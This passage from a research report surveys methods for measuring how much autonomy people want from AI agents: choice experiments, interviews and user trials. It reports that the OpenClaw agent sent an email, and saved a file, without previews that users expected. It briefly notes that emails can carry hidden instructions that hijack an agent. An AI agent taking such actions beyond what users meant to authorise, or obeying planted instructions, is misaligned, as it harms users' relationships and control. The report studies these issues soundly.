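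The descriptions also differed in other ways. The fully autonomous robot could start chores without a command, and the user could take over the taught robot with a controller whenever its behaviour disappointed her. The 1.0-point gap between the two robots therefore combines the effects of who programmed the robot, whether it could act on its own initiative, and whether the user could intervene. An experiment that varied these features separately could show which of them people value.

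Participants also ranked the robots for household tasks, six of which the researchers analysed. They favoured the two robots that act alone for watering plants and fetching the mail. They most often ranked the user-controlled robot first for feeding the dog and for playing board games with an ill mother. The user-controlled robot was also the clear favourite for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medication after surgery, where the fully autonomous robot came last.

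Yang and colleagues interpret this as a growing wish for control as risk increases. Risk is certainly part of it, and half the participants mentioned it for the two health tasks, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Some people wanted a human to control the board-game robot so that the mother would feel less lonely, and for that purpose a hired operator was acceptable. The sample was also very small and mostly young women, and no participant had used the robot in the study.

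### Choices between packages

A ranking shows which option people prefer but not how strongly. A translator may rank an agent that asks before sending anything above one that doesn't, yet choose the second if it costs a dollar less. A discrete choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, measures the strength of preferences by having people choose repeatedly between packages, such as a $5-a-month agent that asks before sending and a $3-a-month agent that doesn't. The researcher varies the features and prices independently to separate their effects on choice.

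The usual analysis assumes that each package has a utility, a number for how attractive it is, made up of the contributions of its features. People do not always choose the package with the higher number, because mood, inattention and details unknown to the researcher also influence them. The logit model turns the difference in utility between packages A and B into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

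The probability of choosing A is 50% when the options have equal utility, and it approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. A computer searches for the contributions to utility that make people's observed choices as likely as possible.

In an invented example, approval before sending adds 0.8 units of utility and each dollar of monthly price subtracts 0.2. Approval is then worth 0.8/0.2 = $4 a month, the price difference that would cancel out its benefit. The agent that asks and costs $5 has a utility of 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, while the agent that doesn't ask and costs $3 has a utility of −0.6. The difference is 0.4, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60, so people choose the asking agent about 60% of the time. If its price rose to $7, people would choose each agent equally often. At $10, only about 35% would choose the asking agent.

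The units reflect only how consistently people choose. If respondents paid closer attention, both numbers might double, to 1.6 and 0.4. Approval would still be worth $4, but 69% of respondents rather than 60% would choose the asking agent in the first comparison. Researchers therefore compare studies by dollar values rather than raw coefficients.

The $4 is also an average, and may not match any one customer's preference. For example, half the customers might pay $12 for approval prompts and the other half might pay $4 to avoid them. A developer who charged everyone $4 for a compulsory prompt would then annoy the second group and undercharge the first. Models that allow preferences to vary between people can detect such a split if each person makes enough choices.

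The simple logit model also handles near-duplicates badly. If the developer adds a second, nearly identical asking agent, the model predicts shares of 37.5% for each asking agent and 25% for the one that doesn't ask. In reality, the two asking agents would mostly take customers from each other, and the one that doesn't ask would keep close to its original 40%.

### Choice experiments on AI systems

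*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tests the trade-off between control and results most directly. In the first of its three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated whether they would rather use a human expert or an algorithm. Each either gave advice and left the final decision to the participant, or decided alone and moved the money automatically. Each also came with a promised annual profit of either 3% or 21%. With both features balanced across the versions, participants showed no clear preference for the human (an average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral).

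Across all three experiments, which had 841 participants and also covered dating, both the final say and the size of the benefit influenced people's choices, and their relative weight varied by context. That counts against the idea that people reject a machine's decisions simply because a machine made them. The result is less useful for setting a default, because the gap between 3% and 21% is very large. Someone who gives up the final say for that much might keep it if the choice were between 10% and 12%.

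*Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues) reports a May 2026 conjoint study of about 2,800 German employees. Freedom to decide when to use the AI influenced their preferences most, and they clearly rejected compulsory use. This finding concerns control over whether to use a system rather than over what it does once running. *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports a more relevant conjoint experiment, on the design of business agents, with 107 software developers, consultants and other professionals. In an earlier stage, 22 people ranked eight design principles, and human control came first.

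The best recent example of pricing is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), in which 1,999 US users each made six choices between two AI assistant subscription plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans varied in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them and whether answers contained sponsored content. Users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training on their conversations at $2.97. They valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive.

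These results suggest that the translator may care more about whether an employee of her email agent's provider reads her clients' messages than about whether those messages end up in training data. But the plans did not vary in how much the assistant did without being asked. There still seems to be no comparable dollar value for approval prompts, or for any step on a scale of autonomy, although the same method could estimate one.

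### Making the answers count

None of these choices cost the respondents anything, and nor did naming a price in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues.

In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, respondents do best by stating the most they would really pay. The translator states her maximum for approval prompts, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her stated maximum, she buys the prompts at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing.

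Suppose the prompts are worth $6 a month to her. If she says $4, hoping for a bargain, and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her a dollar better off. If she says $9 and the price is $8, she pays $8 for something worth $6 to her. Her answer determines whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she cannot do better than saying $6.

Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026) stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid covered the cost of providing it received access at that cost. This cost, which was hidden from bidders, replaced a randomly drawn price. The instructions explained why an honest bid was best, and before bidding, participants had to work out what an invented bidder would pay. This practice matters because the procedure looks like haggling, and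 people who treat it that way bid too low.

A study can attach consequences to choices without using prices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants worked through ten tasks and said for each whether they would like to discuss it with a chatbot. To give these choices a consequence, the researchers carried out one of them for a randomly selected 1% of participants. Those who used the chatbot for that task could not use it for the tenth, and those who declined had to talk to it during the tenth. The tenth choice could not have this consequence because no task followed it.

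This keeps costs low but weakens the incentive. If the researchers pick one of nine choices at random, each has about a 1 in 900 chance of taking effect. That may be enough to discourage careless answers to easy questions, but it gives participants little reason to think hard about difficult ones.

### Liking control and expecting better results

Someone who pays to keep a decision may believe she will decide better than the agent, or may simply like to decide. The difference matters to developers because a more accurate agent could persuade the first kind of user to delegate, but not the second. Economists use "intrinsic value" for what a decision right is worth apart from its results, and "control premium" for what people give up to keep it. The investors in the experiment by Schaap and colleagues might have wanted the final say for either reason, since they could have expected to reject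 bad advice and keep the good.

An experimenter can separate the two reasons by asking participants about their beliefs. Suppose a participant wins $10 if whoever handles a client's email picks the reply that the client prefers. Before choosing who handles it, she estimates the chances of success, with a reward for accuracy, and puts herself at 60% and the agent at 70%. If she keeps the decision anyway, she gives up a dollar in expected winnings by her own estimates. Because the comparison uses those estimates, overconfidence does not distort it. Some people may keep a decision by mistake, so the experimenter also counts those who hand one over despite expecting to do better themselves. A control premium shows up when participants give up expected winnings more often to keep decisions than to hand them over.

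Another method does not assume that people simply maximise expected winnings. The participant first states the lowest success rate at which she would let the agent decide. If she says 75% and her own success rate is 60%, she finds keeping the decision at 60% and handing it over at 75% equally attractive. Later she receives two lottery tickets, one with a 60% chance of $10 and one with a 75% chance, and states the lowest price at which she would sell each. Neither she nor the agent makes a decision in these lotteries, so her prices reflect only money and risk.

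If she did not value control in itself, the two tickets should be worth the same to her, since she had treated the corresponding situations as equal. If she wants $5.70 for the first and $7 for the second, the $1.30 difference is the value she places on deciding. Her dislike of risk affects both prices, so it cannot be mistaken for a preference for control. The method depends on careful answers at each stage. Someone who names 75% as an opening bid, expecting to negotiate, will appear to value control even if she does not.

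Experiments of this kind would be particularly useful for AI agents, but few experiments have studied how people hand decisions to AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, cites a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which had participants formally delegate decisions. Experiments with money prizes would also miss some reasons for keeping control. The translator may want to approve messages because her clients hired her and not her software, and a laboratory task without clients can't measure how much that matters.

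### Hypothetical bias

People tend to overstate what they would pay when they do not have to pay it, which is known as hypothetical bias. The cleanest test is to randomly assign people to answer the same question either hypothetically or with real money, so that any difference must come from the stakes. It is easier to compare survey answers with what people have already done, but the results are harder to interpret.

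In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Among ChatGPT users, 32% had any paid plan, including those whose employer or school paid. Given these figures, the estimated average of $11.20 a month just to avoid human review looks high. This may be partly because Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimates, which therefore describe trade-offs between plans rather than willingness to subscribe.

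The gap need not mean that people exaggerate. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who knew used more protective tools. Zou concludes that users lack information rather than real concern. Many users may also never have been offered a plan with the protection they wanted. Still, Zou cites a 2017 experiment by Athey and colleagues in which small incentives and inconveniences influenced privacy choices more than stated preferences did. Schaap and colleagues similarly cite research in which a stated preference for human advisers did not predict whose advice people used.

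Respondents who are not spending their own money will probably give too little weight to price, and this hypothetical bias inflates the dollar values from the logit model. If the true weight of a dollar in the invented case were 0.4 instead of 0.2, approval would be worth $2 a month rather than $4. Every other feature would also lose half its dollar value, so the ranking of features and the ratios between them would stay the same. Zou likewise describes the dollar figures as relative valuations, not market prices. A developer can reasonably use them to decide which control to build first, but not to set a subscription price.

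This reassurance holds only if the bias affects all features through the price. Respondents may also exaggerate how much they care about features that sound responsible, such as human oversight, and then the ranking would be wrong too. The prices shown may also influence answers. *Preference Measurement*, an online textbook chapter, warns that respondents may take their idea of a normal price from the questionnaire, because the analyst chooses the price levels in a conjoint study.

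Real stakes are the most convincing remedy. Where researchers cannot provide them, they can remind people that money spent on an agent is not available for anything else, or ask people how certain they are that they would buy and count hesitant answers as refusals. A developer with a working product can ask users for the lowest monthly payment they would accept to switch off approval prompts, then carry out the deal for some of them. Even then, the stakes are real only for ordinary email. No researcher can responsibly arrange for the translator's agent to insult her best client, so her price for giving up approval will depend on how likely she thinks a mistake that serious is.

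## Interviews and answers in people's own words

A choice experiment can only measure how much people value the features its designers thought of. If the designers did not distinguish regular clients from new ones, the results cannot show that the translator cares about the difference. Open questions, in a text box or an interview, let people raise such points themselves.

### How "ask me first" becomes a rule with three exceptions

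Suppose the translator chooses "ask me first" in a questionnaire about her email agent. An interviewer could then ask which replies she would not need to see, and which messages she would rather the agent left alone. Her answers might produce this rule: the agent asks before sending anything, except that

- it may confirm a new meeting time with a regular client if her calendar is free;
- it may tell any client that a file has arrived;
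- it must not even draft messages about fees.

If Monday's email comes from a regular client, the agent can accept the move to Friday without asking her. Two of the exceptions give the agent more freedom than "ask me first" and the one about fees gives it less, so no other point on the scale would suit her better.

An interviewer can also ask for reasons, which help the agent handle cases that nobody mentioned. If the translator wants to check replies mainly because she fears offending people, the agent should probably ask before answering a complaint, even a trivial one.

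*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses short texts in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. The texts concern chatbots in general, not autonomy settings. The question invited respondents to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and many added conditions such as "unless otherwise asked". They also meant different things by the same words. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular views. Asking people only to rate the importance of truthfulness would have hidden this disagreement.

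Open answers are much less reliable as evidence of what people do not care about. Only 2% of these respondents asked for privacy, whereas more than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations. The samples differ, and some people may not think of privacy as part of an AI's behaviour. Still, answers averaging 40 words mostly record what comes to mind first. Unlike a text box, an interview lets the researcher ask about topics the person has not mentioned.

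### Where developers draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used open questions to study autonomy directly. They emailed 8,000 software developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses. They dropped 333 respondents who had not finished, had answered in a pattern, had failed an attention check or had never used AI. They dropped another 412 whose written answers had no usable content, which left 448.

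That last exclusion removed nearly half of the otherwise valid responses, and people who write an answer probably have stronger views than people who don't. The researchers also counted "no" and "nope" as filler. A developer with no objections might sincerely answer "no" when asked what AI should not handle, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most permissive people.

For each of two or three areas of their work, such as design or testing, respondents said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels: L1 (no AI), L2 (AI suggests), L3 (AI acts after approval), L4 (AI acts unless vetoed) and L5 (AI acts alone). These correspond to levels 0 to 4 in the car survey.

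The median answer was L3. Developers accepted at most L3 in 74% of answers, L4 in 10% and L5 in 16%. The median was lower, at L2, for design and planning and for a mixed category that included mentoring, learning and communication.

The type of work was one of the clearest predictors of how much autonomy developers accepted. They also accepted more if they had more experience with AI or were more comfortable with risk. They accepted less for tasks they identified with. Neither their years of experience in software nor how valuable they considered the task made a clear difference.

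Choudhuri and colleagues also analysed two steps on the scale separately. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to move from suggestions to AI-produced work (L2 to L3). An increase of one standard deviation in accountability multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.82, which would lower a 60% chance to about 55%. One developer explained that approving code "puts my name on it", and the translator might feel the same about her emails. Developers who identified with a task were less willing to give up the requirement to approve the work (L3 to L4), with the odds multiplied by 0.78, while those who found the task demanding were more willing, with the odds multiplied by 1.20.

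The researchers conclude that the two steps depend on different attitudes, but their estimates support this only weakly. Accountability multiplied the odds by 0.82 at the lower step and 0.91 at the upper one, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. The margins for identity, at 0.89 and 0.78, overlap almost entirely too. Only the estimates for demand differ much between the steps.

Together, the measured predictors explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Including each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. This seems to support a single slider more strongly than the car survey did, where general differences between drivers accounted for 20% of the variation. However, the codes for several tasks often came from the same few sentences, so one sweeping remark ("I want to approve everything") could make a developer look consistent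 across all of them.

### What coding adds and loses

Coding answers, which means assigning each one to a category, lets researchers count them and relate them to other measurements. Choudhuri and colleagues studied 448 developers' opinions about work such as mentoring and unit tests. They separately coded each task that a developer mentioned, giving 1,535 codes. Three language models from different companies assigned the codes using fixed rules based on lists of phrases, and the majority decided. As a check, two researchers coded the answers of 67 participants. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. The researchers' kappa was 0.94 with each other, and 0.95 and 0.92 with the models.

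Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reached agreement of only 0.49 between two human coders. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the developer study used a version of kappa that penalises near misses lightly, and placing answers on an ordered five-level scale is easier than recognising dozens of values. Detailed rules also produce agreement whether or not they capture what people meant. In the developer study, one developer wished that a manager could specify tests and "AI handles it". The coders put this at L5, full automation, but we cannot tell from those words whether he would want someone to look at the tests.

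Coding each task separately would preserve part of the translator's rule, with fees at L1 and file acknowledgements at L5, but it would lose the conditions within a task. She lets the agent confirm meetings on its own, but only with regular clients and only when she is free, which a single level for "scheduling" cannot express. The developer study's rules would also tend to assign her too low a level, because they check for refusals and approval requirements before anything more permissive.

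Despite the paper's title, Choudhuri and colleagues asked about AI's "biggest role" as well as what it should not handle. Asking both was wise, because a question about what AI should not handle implies that there must be something, so people will look for an objection. If asked only that question, the translator would mention fees, and her agent's developer would not learn that she would gladly hand over acknowledgements. The question about AI's "biggest role" has the opposite bias. But they asked for reasons only after the question about refusals, so they probably gathered more arguments for keeping control than for giving it up.

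### Interviews run by language models

A human interviewer might need twenty minutes to draw out the translator's exceptions, and no developer can afford that for every user. Language models make such interviews cheap enough to use in large surveys or when someone first opens an agent. The research on interviews by language models is about interviewing and preferences in general. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Choudhuri and colleagues measured how much autonomy people would accept.

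Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview about asking for help with their studies, conducted by either a small language model or a trained but non-expert person. The model asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text in a similar time. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The model malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day.

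*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews about migration policy with a standard survey of 571 Germans. Supporters of the SPD and FDP parties differed by little more than a point on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Similarly, two users of an AI agent might both choose approval prompts, one to protect client relationships and the other to protect confidential documents.

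Most participants said the interview captured their views much better than the survey, but many would still choose the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Their messages also became shorter after about the tenth exchange. These opinions come from people who finished, and many of those assigned to speak aloud dropped out. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats participants' comfort as evidence that they accept the method, not that their answers are deep or accurate.

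Results may not carry over between models. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions on the newly released GPT-5, the interviews lost focus and the model asked too many questions, so they kept the older GPT-4o. Anthropic has also used a language model to interview people, and a later section compares their answers with usage.

### Generative active task elicitation

The idea of having a model interview a person and then predict their decisions goes back to Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They call it generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and it works as follows:

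1. GPT-4 receives a description of what it should learn and the conversation so far, and writes the question it expects to be most informative.
2. The person answers freely, and the exchange continues for five minutes.
3. GPT-4 receives the transcript with a new case, and estimates the probability that this person would say yes to it.
4. The person judges the same cases, and the researchers compare the answers with the predictions.

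The researchers tried three kinds of question. For the translator, the model could ask about an invented case ("A new client asks for a call tomorrow at eight. Should the agent accept?"), ask a general yes-or-no question ("May the agent accept calls before nine?") or ask an open question ("When would you want to be consulted about a meeting?").

The tasks were to predict which online articles people would read, when they considered it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters they would accept as email addresses. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. For the article task, two more groups labelled examples, which the researchers picked at random for one group and spread across topics for the other. The study had 388 participants, about 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method.

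The score was the probability the model gave the person's real answer. If it predicted a yes with 80% probability, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked the improvement minute by minute, so methods that learned quickly did better. Interviews improved predictions in all three tasks, although for email addresses only the invented cases produced a statistically significant gain. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph in every task, but for the moral cases the sample was too small to be sure. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

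The results for the written paragraphs matter most for agent settings, because a standing instruction such as "always check with me" is the same kind of text. For articles, participants first rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Showing the translator a few awkward emails would probably reveal similar gaps in her instructions.

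Later researchers have tried to improve the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra training raised a model's score for word overlap with reference text from 0.40 to 0.68. The test used simulated users that looked up their answers in a profile. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a comparison interviewer whose instructions recommend offering levels, such as 1 to 5 for the amount of detail. Levels make answers easy to give, but they turn the interview back into a questionnaire. People may also differ in how they like to be asked. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks, though only three people took part in the longer follow-up.

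### When people need help before they can answer

Real users may not yet know what they prefer when an agent asks, unlike simulated users with complete profiles, who can answer any question. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) therefore argue that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. They studied shopping and borrowed a distinction from economics. People can state some preferences when asked, such as a maximum price. They can state others only after seeing examples, and some only after a technical explanation, such as one of how two fabrics differ.

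The translator can immediately say which hours she works. She may need to read ten of the agent's drafts before she knows whether its tone bothers her. To decide whether it should act on incoming mail unsupervised, she needs someone to explain that an email can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. But the study counted any written preference as a success and had no comparison group that answered a second time without help. It shows that people want help and can usually answer after getting it, but it doesn't show whether their answers are good.

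The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but initially knows only a few of the features that matter. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to draw them out. When they had to draw out the preferences, none of the five models exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books.

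The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. These figures depend on the simulation's rules about what shoppers learn from a message, but they show that an interviewer may find out little if it only asks questions.

### Whether informing people also steers them

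CoShop cannot show whether this kind of help changes what people want, because each simulated shopper has a fixed target and an explanation can only bring them closer to it. The translator has no fixed target. She will probably agree to auto-approve if the interviewer first shows her ten excellent drafts, but will probably keep her approval prompts if it starts with the hidden instructions. The interviewer would be telling the truth either way, but a company that wants its customers to rely on the agent has a reason to start with the drafts.

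People may well resent AI that influences them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of respondents objected to such influence, a figure that includes complaints about bias.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews steered people's opinions by comparing people the model had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph. Similar proportions of both groups said yes to each test case, so the interviews did not seem to shift opinions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the groups were small and the proportions could have stayed the same if an interview made some people stricter and others more lenient. GPT-4 was also only asking questions and inventing cases, with no instruction to explain anything.

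Wuttke and colleagues told their interviewer to remain neutral, which is sensible but does not guarantee that it won't influence the answers. Their participants rated it as impartial, but people do not always notice when something has influenced them. Questionnaires can also influence people because, as the same researchers point out, ready-made answers can suggest ideas to them. Withholding the explanation would hardly be more neutral, since the translator would have to decide about a risk she has never heard of.

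A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning new users to see the drafts first, the explanation first or neither, and then comparing the settings they choose. Interviewing them again after a few weeks of use would also help, because many people never change a setting once they have chosen it, so the settings alone would be a poor guide to their current preferences. If the groups give similar answers in the second interview, experience has probably outweighed the first one.

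## Trials in which people use an agent

In a trial, people use an agent, or something that looks like one, while researchers record what they do and ask what they think of it. In an interview, by contrast, the translator can only guess how she would feel if a client answered a message that an agent had sent and she had never read.

### Why use can change the answer

A preference stated before use depends on guesses about how often the agent will ask for approval and how good its work will be, so using the agent can make people stricter or more lenient. If the translator says she wants to approve every reply, she may be picturing three or four prompts a day, and feel differently when she gets thirty. If she says the agent may answer routine mail alone, she may change her mind when it addresses her oldest client as "Dear Sir or Madam".

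A trial can measure the change by asking the same question before and after. The translator might first choose a level on the car survey's scale, from "no help" to "acts alone". While she works, the software logs which drafts she edits, how long she looks at each one before approving it and when she stops the agent. She also answers a few short questions after each task, before she forgets the details. At the end she chooses a level again.

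Some people would change their answer the second time anyway, so the trial also needs a comparison group that answers twice without using the agent. Suppose 20 of 50 users change the level they chose, and so do 12 of 50 people who spent the hour on something else. Using the agent accounts for roughly 8 of the 20 changes.

None of the three trials of AI agents below reports such a comparison, so they are better evidence of how people react to an agent than of how people's wishes change.

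### A hidden person in the agent's place

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants think they are using software, but a hidden researcher, the "wizard", is operating it. This lets researchers test an agent that nobody has built yet and decide exactly when it goes wrong. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method back to a 1971 test of a self-service kiosk for airline tickets. Kelley named it in 1983 and used it to simulate a calendar that people could operate in ordinary language.

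Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, used the method to study agents that click and type on ordinary websites. Most of the researchers worked at Apple, and they recruited 20 engineers, designers and product managers there. Each participant typed requests into a chat window. A researcher in another room carried them out with a mouse and keyboard on a mock holiday-rental or shopping site, while the participant watched the screen and could press a button to interrupt. The sessions lasted 90 minutes, according to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025), which also reports the study.

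Each participant had six tasks. In one, the request was ambiguous, such as a trip to "Springfield" when several towns have that name. Another went smoothly. In a third, the agent got stuck in a loop, and in a fourth it chose the wrong option. The fifth involved spending money, and the sixth involved contacting another person.

Many participants pressed the interrupt button, especially when the agent made a mistake or got stuck. They usually wanted to give it a new instruction. One, whose agent kept failing to find a yellow product, wanted to tell it to forget about the colour and move on.

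The other evidence about when people wanted to step in comes from their comments:

- They wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they could not cancel. One participant wanted to hear nothing until the final click, after the agent had logged in and entered the payment details.
- One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums.
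- They wanted to decide when the agent contacted someone. One found it "a bit scary" that it was about to start a voice call with customer service.
- One wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, although little was at stake, because the process was unfamiliar.
- They disagreed about ambiguous requests. Some wanted the agent to make a sensible guess if a wrong one would do little harm, while others wanted it to stop and ask.

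Participants generally did not expect to watch an agent closely in real life, because close watching would save them little time. One pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough if nobody is watching. A translator who has gone to lunch cannot stop a bad email, so the agent has to pause by itself before sending it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people want to switch between the five user roles described by Feng and colleagues, which range from operator to observer, as the task requires. This is further evidence against a single autonomy setting, though Cheng and colleagues do not say how many participants held each view.

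The comments about money are still stated preferences, since nobody could lose anything on the mock site. The participants were also technically skilled and were talking to colleagues, whom they may have wanted to please.

The hidden human "wizard" who plays the agent makes the mistakes the researchers planned, but not the unforeseen ones that real software also makes. Participants who suspect that a person is responding may also be slower to interrupt. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) notes that people treat machines differently from humans, and that most Wizard-of-Oz experiments have no comparison group that knows about the wizard.

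### Five tasks with a working agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Shiva Pochampally, Shengwei An and Yan Chen of Virginia Tech had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The participants knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. The researchers filled the folders with invented documents and connected a test email account. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes.

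After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions. These are the average answers to three of them, with the tasks in the order in which everyone did them:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
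| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask for approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with any task except the schedule. Their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed, and how much they wanted to check the result themselves, did not differ significantly between tasks. Their wish to approve emails therefore did not simply reflect a general suspicion of the agent.

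This result contrasts sharply with the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which respondents asked for complete automation in a quarter of their answers about communication tasks. The participants and tasks were different, so the contrast does not prove that using an agent changed anyone's mind. But people find it easier to ask for complete automation if they have never seen software send a message in their name.

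### Delegation regret

Pochampally, An and Chen use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that the agent went beyond what she would have authorised, rather than that it made an error. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw sent the email without asking, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One thought sending it unchecked was risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

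Another student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. "Unauthorised" is therefore not quite the right word, at least in this student's case, because the agent followed an explicit instruction and the task also called for sending the email. The lesson for developers is that people may say "send it" when they mean "get it ready to send". If the translator types "tell Anna that Friday works", she may expect to see the message before Anna does.

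In a milder case of regret, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the extra file, which suggests that a short notice afterwards would have been enough. An approval prompt for every new file would annoy people and may be unnecessary.

The researchers inferred regret from the students' written comments, because none of the rating questions covered it. The students had to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, so even satisfied students had a reason to find fault. Still, all 20 named the same fault, which is impressive.

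The students also rated the email as the least successful task, at 3.70, so some of the drop in trust may reflect weaker work rather than the missing approval step. The published averages do not separate these two explanations. Comparing trust among only the students who gave the email full marks for success would help to do so.

### Order, single questions and sample

Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, differences between tasks could partly reflect their position. Tiredness or growing familiarity would probably produce a steady rise or fall, not a jump at the second task followed by a return to normal. Surprise is a more plausible order effect, because the second task, the email, was the first in which the agent's action reached another person. The remaining tasks may have seemed harmless by comparison, and the wish for approval was lower in all three of them than in the first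 task. Five different orders, with four students each, would let every task appear once in every position.

Each rating also came from a single question written for the study. A student who gave a 5 for wanting the agent to ask before acting may have meant that it should always ask before sending email, or she may have been protesting about what had just happened. Asking several questions, such as one about a short thank-you note and another about a request for a deadline extension, would help distinguish these two meanings. Random noise is less of a concern, because the gap of almost two points between the email and every other task is too large for noise to explain.

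The researchers argue that technically skilled students are probably more comfortable with agents than most people, so others would want at least as much approval. This is plausible but far from certain. Before the session, 15 of the 20 participants were worried about security and unintended actions, and people who know less about computers may worry less because they do not know what can go wrong. A freelancer who answers fifty emails a day would also save more time by dropping the approval prompts than a student who sends one.

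The strong reaction may also be specific to this version of OpenClaw, which sent the email without showing it first. After the session, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews. An agent that showed each message for ten seconds before sending it might have satisfied some of them without a formal approval prompt.

### Irreversible, visible to others, or both

Pochampally, An and Chen conclude that students withdrew their trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. The submission check had higher stakes, since choosing the wrong file could cost a student marks, yet its ratings were similar to those of the easy tasks.

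However, five tasks cannot show whether irreversibility or visibility mattered more. The researchers classified the submission check as irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The email was the only task in which the agent itself took an irreversible action, and the only one whose result someone else would see. It was also a social message that could embarrass the student. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

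A better test would vary the two features independently and keep the stakes the same. For the translator's agent, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Nobody else sees it | A client sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Moves an email to another folder | Moves a meeting in a shared calendar |
| Hard to undo | Permanently deletes an old draft | Sends a reply |

The student trial covered only the top left and bottom right cells. The other two matter to a developer because they call for different defaults. If people mainly dislike irreversible actions, the agent should ask before deleting the draft but could move the meeting freely. If they mainly care about what others see, it should ask before moving the meeting but could delete the draft freely. People may also be bothered only slightly by either feature alone but a great deal by the combination.

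### What involvement does to trust and results

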